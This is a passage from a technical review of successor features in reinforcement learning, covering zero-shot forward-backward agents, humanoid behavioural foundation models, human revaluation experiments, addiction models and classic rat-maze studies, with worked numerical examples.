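Cₖ is the size of tank k, and gₖ is the width of the pipe between tanks k and k + 1. The first copy has only one neighbour, and the last slowly drains towards zero. If a parameter is 0.2 in the first copy and 0.6 in the second, and g₁/C₁ is 1/16, the first moves to 0.225. If each tank is twice as large as the one before it and each pipe is half as wide, each copy changes four times more slowly than the one before it, so the ninth changes about 16,000 times more slowly than the second. The slow copies hold an average over long periods and pull the first copy back towards parameters that worked earlier.

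The researchers compared successor features that used the tank method against ordinary learners, methods that reset parts of the network to keep it able to learn, and elastic weight consolidation, which penalises changes to parameters that mattered before. They also applied the tank method to ordinary action values. When the drift was large and recurred, successor features with the tank method did best. The methods that reset parts of the network did worse than those that protected old learning, and one of them failed completely on the humanoid body. Much larger ordinary networks didn't match successor features with the tank method either.

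The results varied more when the drift was smaller or didn't repeat. The table shows whether the tank method worked better on successor features or on action values.

| Body | Mild drift | Moderate drift | Severe drift | Drift that doesn't repeat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah | Action values | Successor features | Successor features | Successor features |
| Walker | Action values | Action values | Successor features | Successor features |
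| Quadruped | Action values | Action values | Successor features | Action values |
| Humanoid | Action values | Successor features | Successor features | Action values |

When the mass followed a random process instead of a wave, the two methods performed about equally. Successor features therefore helped most consistently when old conditions returned, which suggests that the method mainly helps with retention. Six or nine copies worked better than three or none.

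These results don't show reuse without new experience, because the agents received rewards and updated their parameters throughout, and the main scores average performance over all of training. The researchers never stopped an agent's learning to test it at a mass it hadn't encountered. They also note that they didn't directly measure the agents' ability to learn, only their performance.

It is also unclear how much of the gain over action values comes from separating dynamics from reward. For three of the four bodies, the researchers set the learning rate for the reward weights w between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁸, which lets each weight change by a few hundredths at most over 2 million steps. With w almost fixed, the network for ψ is close to an ordinary Q-network with a fixed last layer, and the gain may come from that design.

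Average returns can also hide brief failures. A humanoid that usually walks well but falls whenever its mass peaks could score the same as one that is always a little slow, even though the falls would be much more dangerous in a real robot.

### Tests that are still missing

No experiment in these five studies changed only the dynamics, stopped all learning, and measured how the agent did on its first attempts. The small grid test of robust successor features came closer, but its agents received a correct description of the new dynamics.

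The experiments also can't reveal the kind of reward error that matters most for safe transfer, because in all five the agent received true rewards for at least 1,000 steps after the change. If an agent had wrongly stored 4.5 as the reward for the icy route, a few falls would correct the weight, and the results would show a brief dip followed by fast relearning. Without those rewards, the error would remain. None of the five studies used a reward inferred from an expert.

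In a more direct test, researchers would train an agent until its predictions and reward weights were accurate, change one part of the dynamics, and withhold further rewards. They would then count harmful events from the first step after the change and record whether any signal available to the agent gave advance warning. Repeating the test with a reward that is right only under the old dynamics would show whether the same signal also detects errors in the reward.

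## Pretrained agents that can pursue any given reward

The agents in the last section kept receiving rewards after their environment changed, and used them to relearn. In zero-shot reinforcement learning, an agent gets no rewards during training and learns only how its environment works. Someone then gives it a reward function, or a set of states labelled with their rewards, and it has to act well immediately. *Does Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Exist?* (Touati, Rapin and Ollivier, 2023) allows only elementary computations at that point, with no planning or further learning. It doesn't cover changes to the environment itself, which later researchers have studied.

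### Factoring future visits

Successor features come close to this goal, but each ψ describes one policy, and someone has to choose the features φ first. The forward-backward method, which Touati and Ollivier introduced in 2021, learns features and predictions together for a whole family of policies. Each policy has a task vector z, a list of d numbers. The method approximates that policy's successor representation M as a product:

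M(s, a, s′) ≈ (F(s, a, z) · B(s′)) ρ(s′)

Here ρ(s′) is the share of the training data that comes from state s′. The forward part F describes where the agent will go after taking action a in state s, and the backward part B describes s′ as a destination. The method has three steps:

1. During training, the agent draws many task vectors and adjusts F and B by temporal-difference learning until their product predicts future visits. The policy for z takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z) · z.
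2. When the agent receives a reward r, it computes the task vector z_r, which is the average of r(s)B(s) over states from the training data.
3. In every state, it takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z_r) · z_r.

The product in the last step is the action's value, which is the sum of M(s, a, s′)r(s′) over all states s′. Substituting the approximation for M turns this sum into F times the average of r(s′)B(s′), and that average is z_r.

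In the two-corridor maze, suppose each of the five locations makes up 0.2 of the data, and B has one entry per location. Rewards of 10 in X and 1 in Y give a task vector with 0.2 × 10 = 2 for X and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for Y. The method counts visits from the next state onwards, so going left reaches X with a weight of 0.9, and the matching entry of F is 0.9/0.2 = 4.5. Going left therefore has a value of 4.5 × 2 = 9, and going right has a value of 4.5 × 0.2 = 0.9.

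With fixed φ, the agent would find its weights by regression instead of averaging. The two methods are closely related, since F contains the successor features of a rescaled version of B. Training F is circular, because F predicts the visits of policies that F itself determines. *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* (2026) points out that earlier work assumes an exact solution exists.

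In practice, d is far smaller than the number of states. Touati and colleagues explain why a small d can work. A robot barely moves in one time step, so a few features can't capture its single-step transitions. Over many steps, the influence of the starting point fades, and a few features can describe the transitions. On a ring of rooms, for example, two features, the sine and cosine of the room's angle, are enough to find the shortest way to any room.

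### Rewards that the features cannot express

The agent is sure to act optimally only for rewards that are weighted sums of its features, as *Improving Zero-Shot Offline RL via Behavioral Task Sampling* (2026) notes. For any other reward, it acts as if it had received

r̂(s) = B(s)ᵀ E[BBᵀ]⁻¹ z_r

where E[BBᵀ] is the matrix of average products between features. *Towards Robust Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes this as the method's implicit reward. It is the projection of r onto the features, meaning the weighted sum of features with the smallest squared error on the training data. Nothing in the procedure warns the operator that part of the reward is missing.

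In a ring of 12 rooms, numbered 0 to 11, an agent moves one room left or right at each step, and its only features are the sine and cosine of its angle around the ring. With a prize of 10 in room 0, r̂ is a smooth wave that peaks at 1.67 in room 0 and falls to −1.67 on the opposite side. The agent still takes the shortest route to the prize. Adding a penalty of 10 in room 1 flattens the wave and moves its peak to rooms 9 and 10, where r̂ is 0.83 but the actual reward is 0. The agent then walks back and forth between these two rooms, although it could earn 10 every second step by alternating between rooms 0 and 11.

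An operator could check for this problem before the agent moves by comparing r̂ with r on the labelled states. In the example with the penalty, the mean square of r̂ is only 2 per cent of that of r. But a low figure doesn't prove that the agent will go wrong, because with the prize alone the figure is 17 per cent and the policy is perfect.

The averaging step can also lose part of a reward. Suppose the written reward penalizes falling correctly, but only one in 10,000 training states is a fall. A random sample of 10,000 states has a 37 per cent chance of containing no falls, in which case the penalty doesn't affect z_r. If successor features included one for falling, the operator could put the penalty directly into the weights.

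Some objectives are not sums of rewards. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) shows that the method can miss the best policy for such objectives, for example when that policy has to act at random.

### How well zero-shot methods work

Touati and colleagues compared the forward-backward method with successor features that used ten choices of φ. These included random features, features trained to reconstruct or predict states, and Laplacian features, which are smooth patterns like the sine and cosine on the ring. The 13 tasks covered a maze with 20 goals and three simulated bodies that had to stand, walk, run, flip or jump. The agents learned from up to three existing datasets. They then received 10,000 states labelled with rewards for each task, except in the maze, where they received only the goal. For comparison, the researchers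 also trained a standard agent on the same data with the rewards included.

The forward-backward method reached 81 per cent of the reference agent's score on average, and successor features with Laplacian features reached 74 per cent. No other method did well consistently. In the maze, features that encoded the state failed, probably because they stayed close to the agent's coordinates x and y. Such features describe the agent's state well, but a weighted sum of x and y can only slope in one direction, so it can't single out a goal in the middle of the maze.

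Touati and colleagues list several limits. Their experiments were small, and all the environments were deterministic. The agent can't learn tasks that require behaviour very different from its training data. For large problems, they expect designers will need to build in prior knowledge, for example by letting B see only the parts of the state that rewards may depend on.

In *TD-JEPA*, Bagatella, Pirotta and colleagues (2025) train an agent to predict its own features of future states. The agent learns one set of features to describe its current state and another to describe tasks, and it still projects each new reward onto the task features. They tested the agent on 65 tasks. The table shows average returns out of 1,000 for the simulated bodies and a point-mass task, and success rates for a second group of navigation and manipulation tasks.

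| Tasks | Input | Forward-backward | TD-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bodies and point mass | Body measurements | 648.2 | 661.2 |
| Bodies and point mass | Images | 456.2 | 628.8 |
| Navigation and manipulation | Body measurements | 39.0% | 38.0% |
| Navigation and manipulation | Images | 39.9% | 41.3% |

The only large gain was for the first group with images. Implementation also matters a lot. With the researchers' tuning and network design, one older method scored 2.4 times as high on images as it did in its original publication.

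### Humanoid robots

Researchers call these agents behavioural foundation models. *BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) trained one in simulation and ran it on a real Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 controlled joints. Simple rewards for speed, wrist height or pelvis height made it walk, raise its arms or sit. Adding two rewards made it walk backwards with its arms raised. However, the agent doesn't maximise the given reward alone, because its training also favours human-like movement and penalises unsafe behaviour such as pushing joints to their limits.

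To prepare the robot for the real world, Li and colleagues varied masses, friction and other properties in the simulation. The agent trained this way scored 221.9 on reward tasks. An agent that was trained and tested without the variation, and had access to the full simulated state, scored 299.3. The gap was much smaller for copying motions and reaching poses. They suspect that varied training data make the averaging step less reliable. For one reward, most samples of states worked well, but some led to very poor behaviour.

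Despite the variation in training, the robot lost its balance and hit something within 5 seconds when it tried to stand on one leg with an extra 4 kg on its torso. The researchers then searched for a better task vector by trial and error, adding a reward for keeping the right foot off the ground. With the new vector and the same network, the robot balanced for more than 15 seconds. A similar search reduced the tracking error of a leap by about 29 per cent when the floor had different friction.

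The new vector represents both the task and a correction for the extra weight, so it may work badly if someone removes the weight.

### Training on mixed dynamics

*Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics* (Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues, 2025) shows that training an agent on data from many environments can make it worse in all environments, including new ones, because the forward-backward method averages over futures that can't occur in the same environment.

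Suppose half the data come from the original two-corridor maze and half from the version with swapped paths. Going left leads to X in one maze and Y in the other, so the agent predicts a weight of 0.45 for each, and it predicts the same for going right. With rewards of 10 and 1, both directions appear to be worth 0.45 × 11 = 4.95. In each maze, however, one direction is worth 9 and the other 0.9. More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because the average is already correct for the mixture.

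Bobrin and colleagues therefore add a network that takes a short, reward-free record of movements and summarises the environment's dynamics in a vector h. They train this network so that h helps predict the next state. F takes h as an additional input, so it can make different predictions for each environment. B stays the same across environments, because giving it h made the results worse. They call this method Belief-FB. A second version, Rotation-FB, also draws the training task vectors from a region around h, so that policies for different environments interfere less.

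They tested both methods on four-room grids with moving doors, point-mass mazes, a simulated ant in wind, and a task with objects and low friction. The table shows scores in environments not in the training data. The ant's scores are returns, and higher scores are better in every environment.

| Method | Four rooms | Point mass | Ant in wind | Low friction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward-backward | 0.15 | 0.10 | 250 | 0.20 |
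| Forward-backward with environment labels | 0.10 | 0.08 | 50 | 0.00 |
| Belief-FB | 0.40 | 0.45 | 550 | 0.45 |
| Rotation-FB | 0.61 | 0.55 | 640 | 0.55 |

The blending also lowered scores in the training environments. In the four rooms, the ordinary method scored 0.25 in those environments, Belief-FB 0.70 and Rotation-FB 0.85. The agent with environment labels scored highest, at 0.90, but a label is useless for an environment the agent has never seen. An agent that infers h can place a new wind direction between or beyond those it was trained on.

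This is close to the direct test that the studies in the last section lacked. Unlike in the main test by Nikulski and colleagues, the agent has to infer the new dynamics itself. It does so from a record of its own random movements, and it performed poorly when that record was shorter than one episode of 100 steps. A real robot could do harm while moving at random, and the scores don't include harmful events.

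Inferring the environment corrects the agent's predictions but doesn't change the reward. If the operator's reward gives 4.5 for being on the icy route, the agent will still use 4.5, however well h describes the ice. Bobrin and colleagues also note that their methods still only handle rewards that are linear in the features.

Experiments with another kind of agent support the idea of inferring dynamics from recent experience. *Scaling to Adapt* (2026) tests a world model, a network that predicts the next state, on unseen combinations of rules. Giving the fixed network examples from the new environment raised its accuracy from 31.6 to 69.3 per cent. In a separate test, a planner using the model succeeded in 40.8 per cent of attempts with examples and 7.7 per cent without them. Mismatching actions and outcomes in the examples lowered success to 6.5 per cent, so the agent depends on examples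 that show what each action actually did.

How much an agent gains from inferring hidden dynamics depends on what it can already see. *When Does Dynamics Randomization Test Context Inference?* (Smirnov, Ennadir and colleagues, 2026) measured how much knowing a hidden wind would improve predictions on a grid. In the states that a randomly moving agent visited, the benefit was only about 9 per cent of the benefit averaged evenly over the grid's interior, mainly because the wind had already pushed the agent to one side and its position revealed the wind direction. A test with varied dynamics can therefore show little gain even if the agent infers them well.

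### The same reward on different terrain

A robot with a depth camera can detect some changes in its environment directly. *P-BFM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives terrain information to F and camera images to the policy, but gives neither to B. A reward for walking forwards therefore produces the same task vector on flat ground and on stairs, and the policy uses the images to adjust the robot's steps. The policy trained on varied simulated terrain without demonstrations of how to move on it, and was also run on a real G1, including on stairs and slopes.

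In simulation, the robot was disturbed on seven types of terrain while it followed recorded motions. With the new model, which could see the terrain, it recovered in 41.2 per cent of trials with motions from the training data and in 61.4 per cent with new ones. With a forward-backward model that couldn't see the terrain, the rates were 3.4 and 16.6 per cent. Vision may not account for the whole difference, because the new model also received explicit instructions for heading and speed, and a recovery counted only if the robot returned to the right heading and speed. Without the heading instruction, the new model's rates fell to 20.7 and 39.5 per cent.

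Wang and colleagues also rescale every task vector to the same length. This is harmless when rewards differ only in scale, but it hides how much of a reward the projection has lost, because a reward that the features barely express gets a task vector as long as any other.

Leaving the terrain out of B's inputs also limits which rewards the robot can pursue. B can represent "stay off the stairs" only through what the robot's posture reveals about where it is standing. Objects pose the same problem, so *I-BFM* (2026) includes their states in the representation, which lets an operator also reward the robot for what happens to them.

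## Revaluation experiments with people

Engineers decide whether an artificial agent stores successor features, but researchers have to infer what a person stores from the characteristic mistakes that person makes. As in the two-corridor maze, someone who relies on stored successor predictions should adapt when rewards change but not when paths change further along. A planner should adapt to both changes, and a model-free learner to neither.

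### Swapping the rewards or the paths

In 2017, Ida Momennejad and colleagues published two experiments that compare these cases. In the first, 58 participants each played 20 short games with six images. Suppose image 1 leads to image 3 and then to image 5, which pays $10, while image 2 leads to 4 and then to 6, which pays $1. Participants made no choices along the way. They watched the images and sorted each one as a face, a scene or an object, which kept them attentive. Each game had three phases:

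1. **Learning:** participants saw both full sequences, then rated on a sliding scale which starting image led to more money.
2. **Relearning:** the sequences started from the middle images, 3 and 4. In eight games, the rewards of images 5 and 6 had swapped. In another eight, the paths had swapped, so that 3 led to 6 and 4 led to 5. In four control games, nothing had changed.
3. **Test:** participants rated the two starting images again.

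Both swaps make image 2 the better start, and the revaluation score measures how far a participant's rating moved towards it.

Participants never saw images 1 and 2 during relearning, so to answer correctly they had to combine what they learned in different phases. If relearning had included those images, even a model-free learner would have corrected its values from direct experience. *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control*, which uses the same task, notes that researchers traditionally took success after either swap as a sign of model-based learning.

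Participants adapted to both swapped rewards and swapped paths, but they adapted better to swapped rewards. The study's t-statistics imply that scores for swapped rewards exceeded control scores by 1.33 standard deviations of the difference between conditions, scores for swapped paths exceeded control scores by 1.19, and scores for swapped rewards exceeded those for swapped paths by only 0.38. Participants also took longer to answer after the paths had swapped.

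### A new reward off the usual route

People might find it harder to learn about paths than about rewards. The second experiment tested this possibility with a third kind of change, called policy revaluation. Momennejad and colleagues recruited 115 people online and excluded 27 who failed to learn the best choices in at least one condition.

The remaining 88 participants moved through the rooms of a castle. From room 1 they could go to room 2 or 3, and from there to one of three final rooms with rewards. In every condition, the best plan at first was to go through room 3 to room 6. During relearning, participants made nine trips, none starting in room 1. In the policy condition, a large reward appeared in room 4, which they could reach only through room 2. As in the maze with the door to Z, the paths stayed the same but the best choice in room 2 changed, so successor predictions stored for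 room 1 were out of date.

Participants then made a single choice in room 1. Compared with the control condition, the odds of switching were about 22 times as high after reward revaluation, 12 times after policy revaluation and 10 times after transition revaluation. The difference between policy and transition revaluation wasn't significant. A planner whose only weakness was learning paths slowly would have done equally well after policy and reward revaluation, because both change only the rewards.

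### Mixing stored predictions with planning

Pure planning, pure model-free learning and a mixture of the two all fail to fit these results, because each predicts equal performance in every condition. A planner would succeed in all of them, a model-free learner would fail in all of them, and a mixture would fall in between. A learner that used only successor predictions would find reward revaluation easiest, as people did, but it would fail completely in the other conditions.

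Momennejad and colleagues therefore favour a hybrid. In its simplest form, people average the values from successor predictions and from planning. In the first experiment's example, both methods favour image 2 by $9 after the rewards swap. After the paths swap, planning favours image 2 by $9 and the outdated predictions favour image 1 by $9. If planning has a weight of 0.8, the combined preference for image 2 is

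0.8 × 9 − 0.2 × 9 = 5.4

Before either swap, both methods favoured image 1 by $9. The preference therefore shifts by $18 when the rewards swap and by $14.40 when the paths swap. Dividing the second shift by the first gives the weight on planning.

This hybrid fits the average scores well, but the fit adds little evidence for the model. The control score is close to zero anyway, and the model's two free parameters, the weight on planning and the scale of the ratings, are enough to match the other two averages.

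Planning could also update the stored predictions between trials. The brain might replay remembered steps, changing the prediction for image 1 before the participant is asked about it. People answered more slowly after the paths swapped, which suggests that some planning happened at the moment of choice. However, the experiments can't establish how the two methods combine.

### Updating predictions without going back

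Geerts, Burgess and Stachenfeld (2020), in *Probabilistic Successor Features Allow for Flexible Behaviour*, explain the partial success without assuming planning or replay. Their agent stores successor predictions and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how uncertain each prediction is and how errors in different predictions are related. If image 1 has always led to image 3, a wrong prediction for image 3 probably means the prediction for image 1 is wrong too.

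The agent learns with a Kalman filter, a standard method for updating uncertain estimates. After each step it computes the usual prediction error δ for the image it has just left, then updates the predictions for every image j:

M(j, ·) ← M(j, ·) + kⱼδ

In ordinary temporal-difference learning, kⱼ is zero except for the image the agent has just left. Here it depends on the covariance:

k = Σh / (hᵀΣh + σ²)

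The vector h has a 1 for the image just left and −γ for the next one, and σ² is the variance of the observations. (The full method also adds a little uncertainty to Σ at every step.)

With the settings of Geerts and colleagues, and ignoring that added uncertainty, we can work out how much the agent learns about image 1 when it first sees image 3 lead to image 6. If it has previously watched the original sequence n times, its predictions for image 1 change by

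0.9 × n/(n + 10)

times as much as its predictions for image 3. This is 0.08 after one viewing and 0.45 after ten. A full correction would need a factor of 0.9, which is γ, so after ten viewings the agent makes half the necessary change. In Geerts and colleagues' simulation, the agent likewise adapted partly to swapped paths, as people did.

This method doesn't have to store past experiences or spend time replaying them, but it needs a covariance for every pair of states. Its predictions still depend on the policy the agent followed while learning. Geerts and colleagues therefore expect it to do worse than replay when the best policy changes, a difference that could help experimenters tell the two explanations apart.

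### A larger study with a different pattern

Musial, Hall-McMaster and colleagues (2026), in *The successor representation in high-risk drinking and alcohol-related contexts*, ran a bigger version of the castle task online with 520 people who drink alcohol. Half were high-risk drinkers and half were low-risk, according to a questionnaire. Half of each group collected cash in a virtual apartment, and the other half collected glasses of their favourite drink in a virtual bar.

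Each environment had ten states and four paths. Participants made 24 learning trips and had to take each path once in the first four. They then made nine relearning trips that began in later states, followed by five test choices from the start without feedback.

The 130 low-risk drinkers who did the apartment task are the closest match to the earlier participants. They again adapted much better to new rewards than to changed paths. After the paths changed, they switched no more often than in the control condition, so they did not show even the partial success seen in 2017. But they did as well on policy revaluation as on reward revaluation.

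| Change during relearning | Planning | Successor predictions for the usual policy | People in 2017 | Low-risk drinkers in the apartment, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards | Adapts | Adapts | Adapted best | Adapted |
| Paths | Adapts | Fails | Adapted partly | Did not adapt |
| New reward off the usual route | Adapts | Fails | Adapted partly | Adapted |

This pattern is a problem for all the explanations above. The Kalman filter and a hybrid with planning should both allow some success when paths change. Ordinary successor predictions should fail when the best policy changes.

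Musial and colleagues consider two alternatives. One is a planner who learns about rewards faster than about paths, which the 2017 results seemed to rule out. The other is a set of successor predictions for a random policy, which gives some weight to every path, even those the person rarely takes. In the maze with the door to Z, left is worth about 8.5 and right 8.1 under these predictions, so the agent correctly goes left. The forced trips at the start may have encouraged people to form such predictions.

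The researchers consider the random policy, combined with some model-free learning, more likely. It fitted the choices slightly better. Participants also answered faster after path changes (552 milliseconds) than after reward changes (599 milliseconds), which counts against planning because planning should take time. In 2017, people answered more slowly after path changes, which Momennejad and colleagues took as a hint of planning. Response times therefore don't clearly show which method people use, or whether they notice that their predictions have failed.

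Giving people more relearning trips from the later states could help decide between the explanations. A planner who learns slowly about paths would improve, but stored successor predictions for the start would stay wrong.

### How people learn the predictions

Revaluation tests show what people have stored at the end of training. In *Trial-by-trial learning of successor representations in human behavior*, Kahn, Bassett and Daw (2025) used reaction times to examine how the predictions form. Participants saw a sequence of 1,500 cues and pressed the matching keys as fast as they could. Unknown to them, the sequence was a random walk on a network of 15 cues. They responded faster to cues they expected. Each of the three types of network had 173 to 185 participants.

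In one type of experiment, the cues formed three clusters. People responded more slowly when the sequence moved into a new cluster, even though that step was as likely as any other. Unlike predictions of only the next cue, successor predictions can explain this because they cover several steps, over which the sequence usually stays within a cluster.

The researchers compared two ways to learn such predictions. In bootstrapping, the agent updates each state's predictions from those of the next state. With eligibility traces, it keeps a fading record of recent states and updates the predictions for all of them when something new happens. After seeing A, B and C in a row, a learner with traces immediately predicts that C will follow A, while one that only bootstraps must first see A lead to B again.

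A parameter λ sets the balance between the two, from pure bootstrapping at 0 to almost entirely traces at 1. Average estimates of λ were between 0.64 and 0.79 for the three networks, and fixing λ at 1 made the fit worse. In a separate comparison of matched sequences, people responded about 30 milliseconds faster when a trace could have taught them to expect the cue. A similar test for bootstrapping found no clear effect, but it had about a sixth as many observations and could have missed an effect of the same size.

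The difference matters when someone walks through a changed environment from the beginning. In the two-corridor maze, an agent that only bootstraps learns nothing new about the start on its first trip after the paths swap, because it still predicts X from room A when it enters. With traces and a λ of 0.75, the first trip also corrects the predictions for the start, by about two thirds as much as those for A. But traces don't help in a revaluation test, because the relearning phase never includes the start.

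Recency influenced reaction times more than any of these predictions did. A model that tracked only how often each cue had recently appeared fitted better than successor predictions alone, and a combination of both fitted best. The task involved no rewards or choices, so it can't establish that people use the same predictions to plan.

### Relying less on predictions that fail

Kahn and Daw (2025) point out in *Humans rationally balance detailed and temporally abstract world models* that a revaluation test yields only one informative choice after long training and retraining, which makes it hard to measure differences between people or changes in one person over time. They designed a treasure hunt in which 100 participants each chose between two islands 200 times, and each time then chose between two boats at that island. Between these choices, one of the boats visited the participant's home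 island and showed whether it had treasure.

A planner values an island by its better boat, while someone who uses successor predictions averages over the boats they have recently chosen there. Suppose the boats on island A have treasure with probabilities of 0.15 and 0.85, those on island B with probabilities of 0.325 and 0.675, and a participant always picks the better boat. The probabilities for the boats they had been picking then fall to 0.325 on A and 0.15 on B, while those for the other boats rise to 0.675 and 0.85. Successor predictions now favour A, but the best boat is on B. After some other changes, successor predictions still favour the island with the best boat.

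Participants mixed planning with successor predictions, in proportions that varied from person to person. They relied less on successor predictions when their future choices became harder to predict. People can therefore adjust when stored predictions become unreliable, at least while they keep receiving rewards. However, each island always led to the same two boats, so the experiment tested how people respond to outdated policies rather than to changed dynamics.

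### Outdated predictions and addiction

Momennejad and colleagues describe reliance on successor predictions as a subtler form of habit, and other researchers have asked whether it contributes to addiction. Shimomura, Kato and Morita (2021), in *Rigid reduced successor representation as a potential mechanism for addiction*, model a person's trip to the pub after work as ten states, from leaving the desk to getting a beer with a reward of 1. After years of this routine, the person represents each state by a single number, the discounted prediction of reaching the beer. With γ = 0.97, the number for the first state is 0.76. In the model, these numbers stay fixed when the person's behaviour changes.

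The person then tries to resist, staying put 75 per cent of the time at each state before the last. Reaching the beer now takes much longer, so the true value of the first state falls to about 0.35, but the stored prediction is still 0.76. Each pause produces a small negative prediction error, which lowers the weight w on the beer. When the beer comes, it is worth more than w predicts, and the positive error raises w again.

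With the model's learning rate of 0.5, its equations give an average positive error of about 0.4 on every visit, no matter how many visits there are. A learner with a separate value for each state would have no such error, because the last state would always be worth exactly 1. Neuroscientists think dopamine signals prediction errors, and that addictive drugs may mimic a positive error that never goes away. The model produces a similar signal without a drug, so it could also apply to gambling.

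The effect occurs because the model, like Russek and colleagues' model, trains w on errors in long-run value. If the person instead fitted w to the immediate reward, w would stay at 1 and the beer would cause no surprise. The 2021 paper reports only simulations.

All three researchers co-wrote the study by Musial and colleagues, which looked for signs of this mechanism. Someone with such a reduced representation should adapt less well when a reward appears in a state that had none before, but the researchers found no such difference in the high-risk drinkers. The high-risk group also didn't rely more on successor predictions in general, although 228 of its 260 members met the criteria for alcohol use disorder on a questionnaire. In the virtual bar, both groups relied slightly less on successor predictions and more on model-free learning.

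These results are evidence against a general tendency to use outdated predictions. They are a weaker test of the rigid representation itself, because participants learned each environment in 24 trips, while the model describes a routine followed for many years.

The preprint *Beyond model-based and model-free learning* (2026) attributes addictive behaviour to poor learning of successor features. It compares 83 men with substance use disorder and 43 controls, using a model in which complex policies carry a mental cost. One example shows how a person could know the rewards and still choose badly. One room leads to a reward of 0 or 8, and another to a reward of 10 or −16. Someone who knows that they can always reach the outcome they choose prefers the second room, 10 to 8. Someone who believes that their choice works only 70 per cent of the time values the first room at 0.7 × 8 = 5.6 and the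 second at

0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 16 = 2.2

so they settle for 8. These predictions are incomplete and not outdated, so more practice could correct them.

The groups also differed in ways that could affect learning. The controls had an average of 11.9 years of education, compared with 7.9 for the patients. On a test of nonverbal reasoning, the controls scored 17.1 and the patients 9.5. The study controlled for age and education when it related the model's parameters to symptoms. Reasoning scores were missing for about half the participants, which makes it hard to separate the effects of addiction from those of general ability.

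### From a few rooms to real planning

These tasks show that people can know each part of a changed environment and still fail to put the parts together. The size of the effect is harder to generalize to everyday life. In the castle, a planner compares only four routes, while a journey with 20 two-way choices has about a million. Planning therefore takes unusually little effort in the laboratory, and people may depend more on stored predictions elsewhere. Musial and colleagues suggest that their larger environment may have discouraged planning, though it also differed from the castle in other ways.

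Averages from a single test choice also can't show how each person chooses. If half the participants switch, everyone may be mixing two methods, or half may be planning and the other half not. Excluding people who failed to learn the original task, almost a quarter of the castle group, leaves out those who might struggle most with a change.

Participants in every revaluation task saw the true rewards during relearning, as did the artificial agents tested under changed dynamics, so these tests can't reveal a wrong belief about what is worth pursuing.

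Even within one task, different measurements can point to different representations. In *The successor representation subserves hierarchical abstraction for goal-directed behavior* (2024), participants explored a virtual museum with several wings. Successor predictions best explained their response times, but a model that explicitly represented the wings best explained their choices.

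## Rats, mice and people in changing mazes

Psychologists tested animals with changed rewards and changed paths long before anyone described successor predictions. The best-known experiments come from Edward Tolman's laboratory, and researchers still cite them as evidence that animals plan with an internal map.

### Latent learning, detours and shortcuts

In a latent learning experiment, rats first explore a maze that contains no food. Menezes, Zeng and Cheng (2026) summarise the early results in *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*. The rats' errors didn't clearly decline while the maze was empty, but when food appeared at the end 3 to 11 days later, they had a clear advantage over rats that had received food from the start without exploring first. Payam Piray and Nathaniel Daw describe another version in *Linear reinforcement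 learning in planning, grid fields, and cognitive control*. Rats foraged in a maze with food in two end boxes, then received shocks in one of them. On their next run they avoided the path to that box, although they hadn't walked it since the shocks.

Tolman and his student Charles Honzik also tested detours. As *Spatial Learning and Action Planning in a Prefrontal Cortical Network Model* describes, three paths of different lengths led from the start to the food. The two shorter paths shared their last stretch, so a block there closed both. A rat that met the block on the shortest path and then went straight to the longest seemed to have worked out that the middle path was closed too. An agent that had only learned successor predictions would try the middle path first, because it would not yet have corrected its predictions for that path.

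Tolman concluded that rats have a "cognitive map", a flexible internal representation of how places relate to each other. Spiers and Gilbert (2015), in *Solving the detour problem in navigation*, note that other researchers have disputed the behavioural evidence for it. Detours are a better test of planning than latent learning, which is weak evidence because only the rewards change and stored successor predictions can handle that.

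In Tolman's most famous test of the map, in 1946, his group trained rats to reach food by a winding path, then blocked the path and opened a fan of new ones. Of the 53 rats that made a choice, 19 took the shortcut, a path that led almost directly to the food's old location. That was about four times as many as chance would predict. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on* (Duvelle and Grieves, 2026) reviewed 47 such experiments, including the original, with rats, squirrel monkeys and people. The subjects chose the shortcut more often than chance in only 17 per cent of the experiments, and favoured paths next to the one they had trained on in 32 per cent.

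The original maze also had a lamp behind the food, so the rats may simply have headed for the light. In *Failure to demonstrate short-cutting in a replication and extension*, Wilson and Wilson (2018) removed such cues from a virtual version of the maze, and people no longer chose the most direct corridor. These failures are evidence against an accurate sense of direction and distance, but they don't favour successor predictions over planning, because a planner that knows only the steps it has already taken has no information about a new path either.

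The evidence from detour experiments is weaker than its reputation. Russek and colleagues point out that Tolman and Honzik's results were mixed. Many later studies found that animals take the shortest remaining route after a block, but the animals discovered the block after setting out from the usual start. Along the way, they could learn directly that the early part of the route no longer led to food, so ordinary updating of successor predictions might be enough to explain the detour. In a stricter test, the animal would first meet the barrier from the adjacent square, as Russek and colleagues' simulated agent did.

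### Three ways to learn the predictions

Even if animals pass this stricter test, they may still use successor predictions, because there are several ways to learn them. Russek and colleagues compare three:

- **Direct experience.** This is the ordinary version, which corrects only the state the agent has just left and therefore fails the detour test.
- **Recomputing from single steps.** The agent learns where each action leads and how often it has taken each action. Before every choice, it combines these into the matrix T and recalculates M from scratch.
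- **Replay.** The agent remembers individual steps and goes over them again between choices, updating its predictions as if it were taking those steps now.

Recomputing solves the detour, because one corrected step changes the predictions for every state that leads to it. It still fails when a new reward changes the best policy, as in the maze with the door to Z, because T contains the agent's old choices. This limit comes from Russek and colleagues' assumption that one brain area computes the predictions and passes them to another that stores the rewards, so the first area can't work out which actions have become best. An artificial agent needn't have this restriction.

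Replay avoids the problem because the agent can use its current reward weights when it replays old steps. For each remembered step, it assumes it will next take the action that now looks best, not the one it took at the time. In the two-corridor maze, suppose the agent has corrected its predictions for rooms A and B after the path swap. It then replays the steps "left leads to A" and "right leads to B" with a learning rate of 0.1. After seven replays of each, the value of left has fallen from 8.1 to 4.3 and the value of right has risen from 0.81 to 4.6, so the agent now goes right without having made another trip.

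The agent has to favour recent memories, though, because replaying the old step from A to X as often as the new one from A to Y partly restores the outdated prediction. In Russek and colleagues' simulation of a new reward in a grid of 100 squares, the agent replayed 10,000 remembered steps before its first test.

Dyna-Q, an older method, also replays steps but uses them to update stored values instead of successor predictions. The table shows which tests each method can pass.

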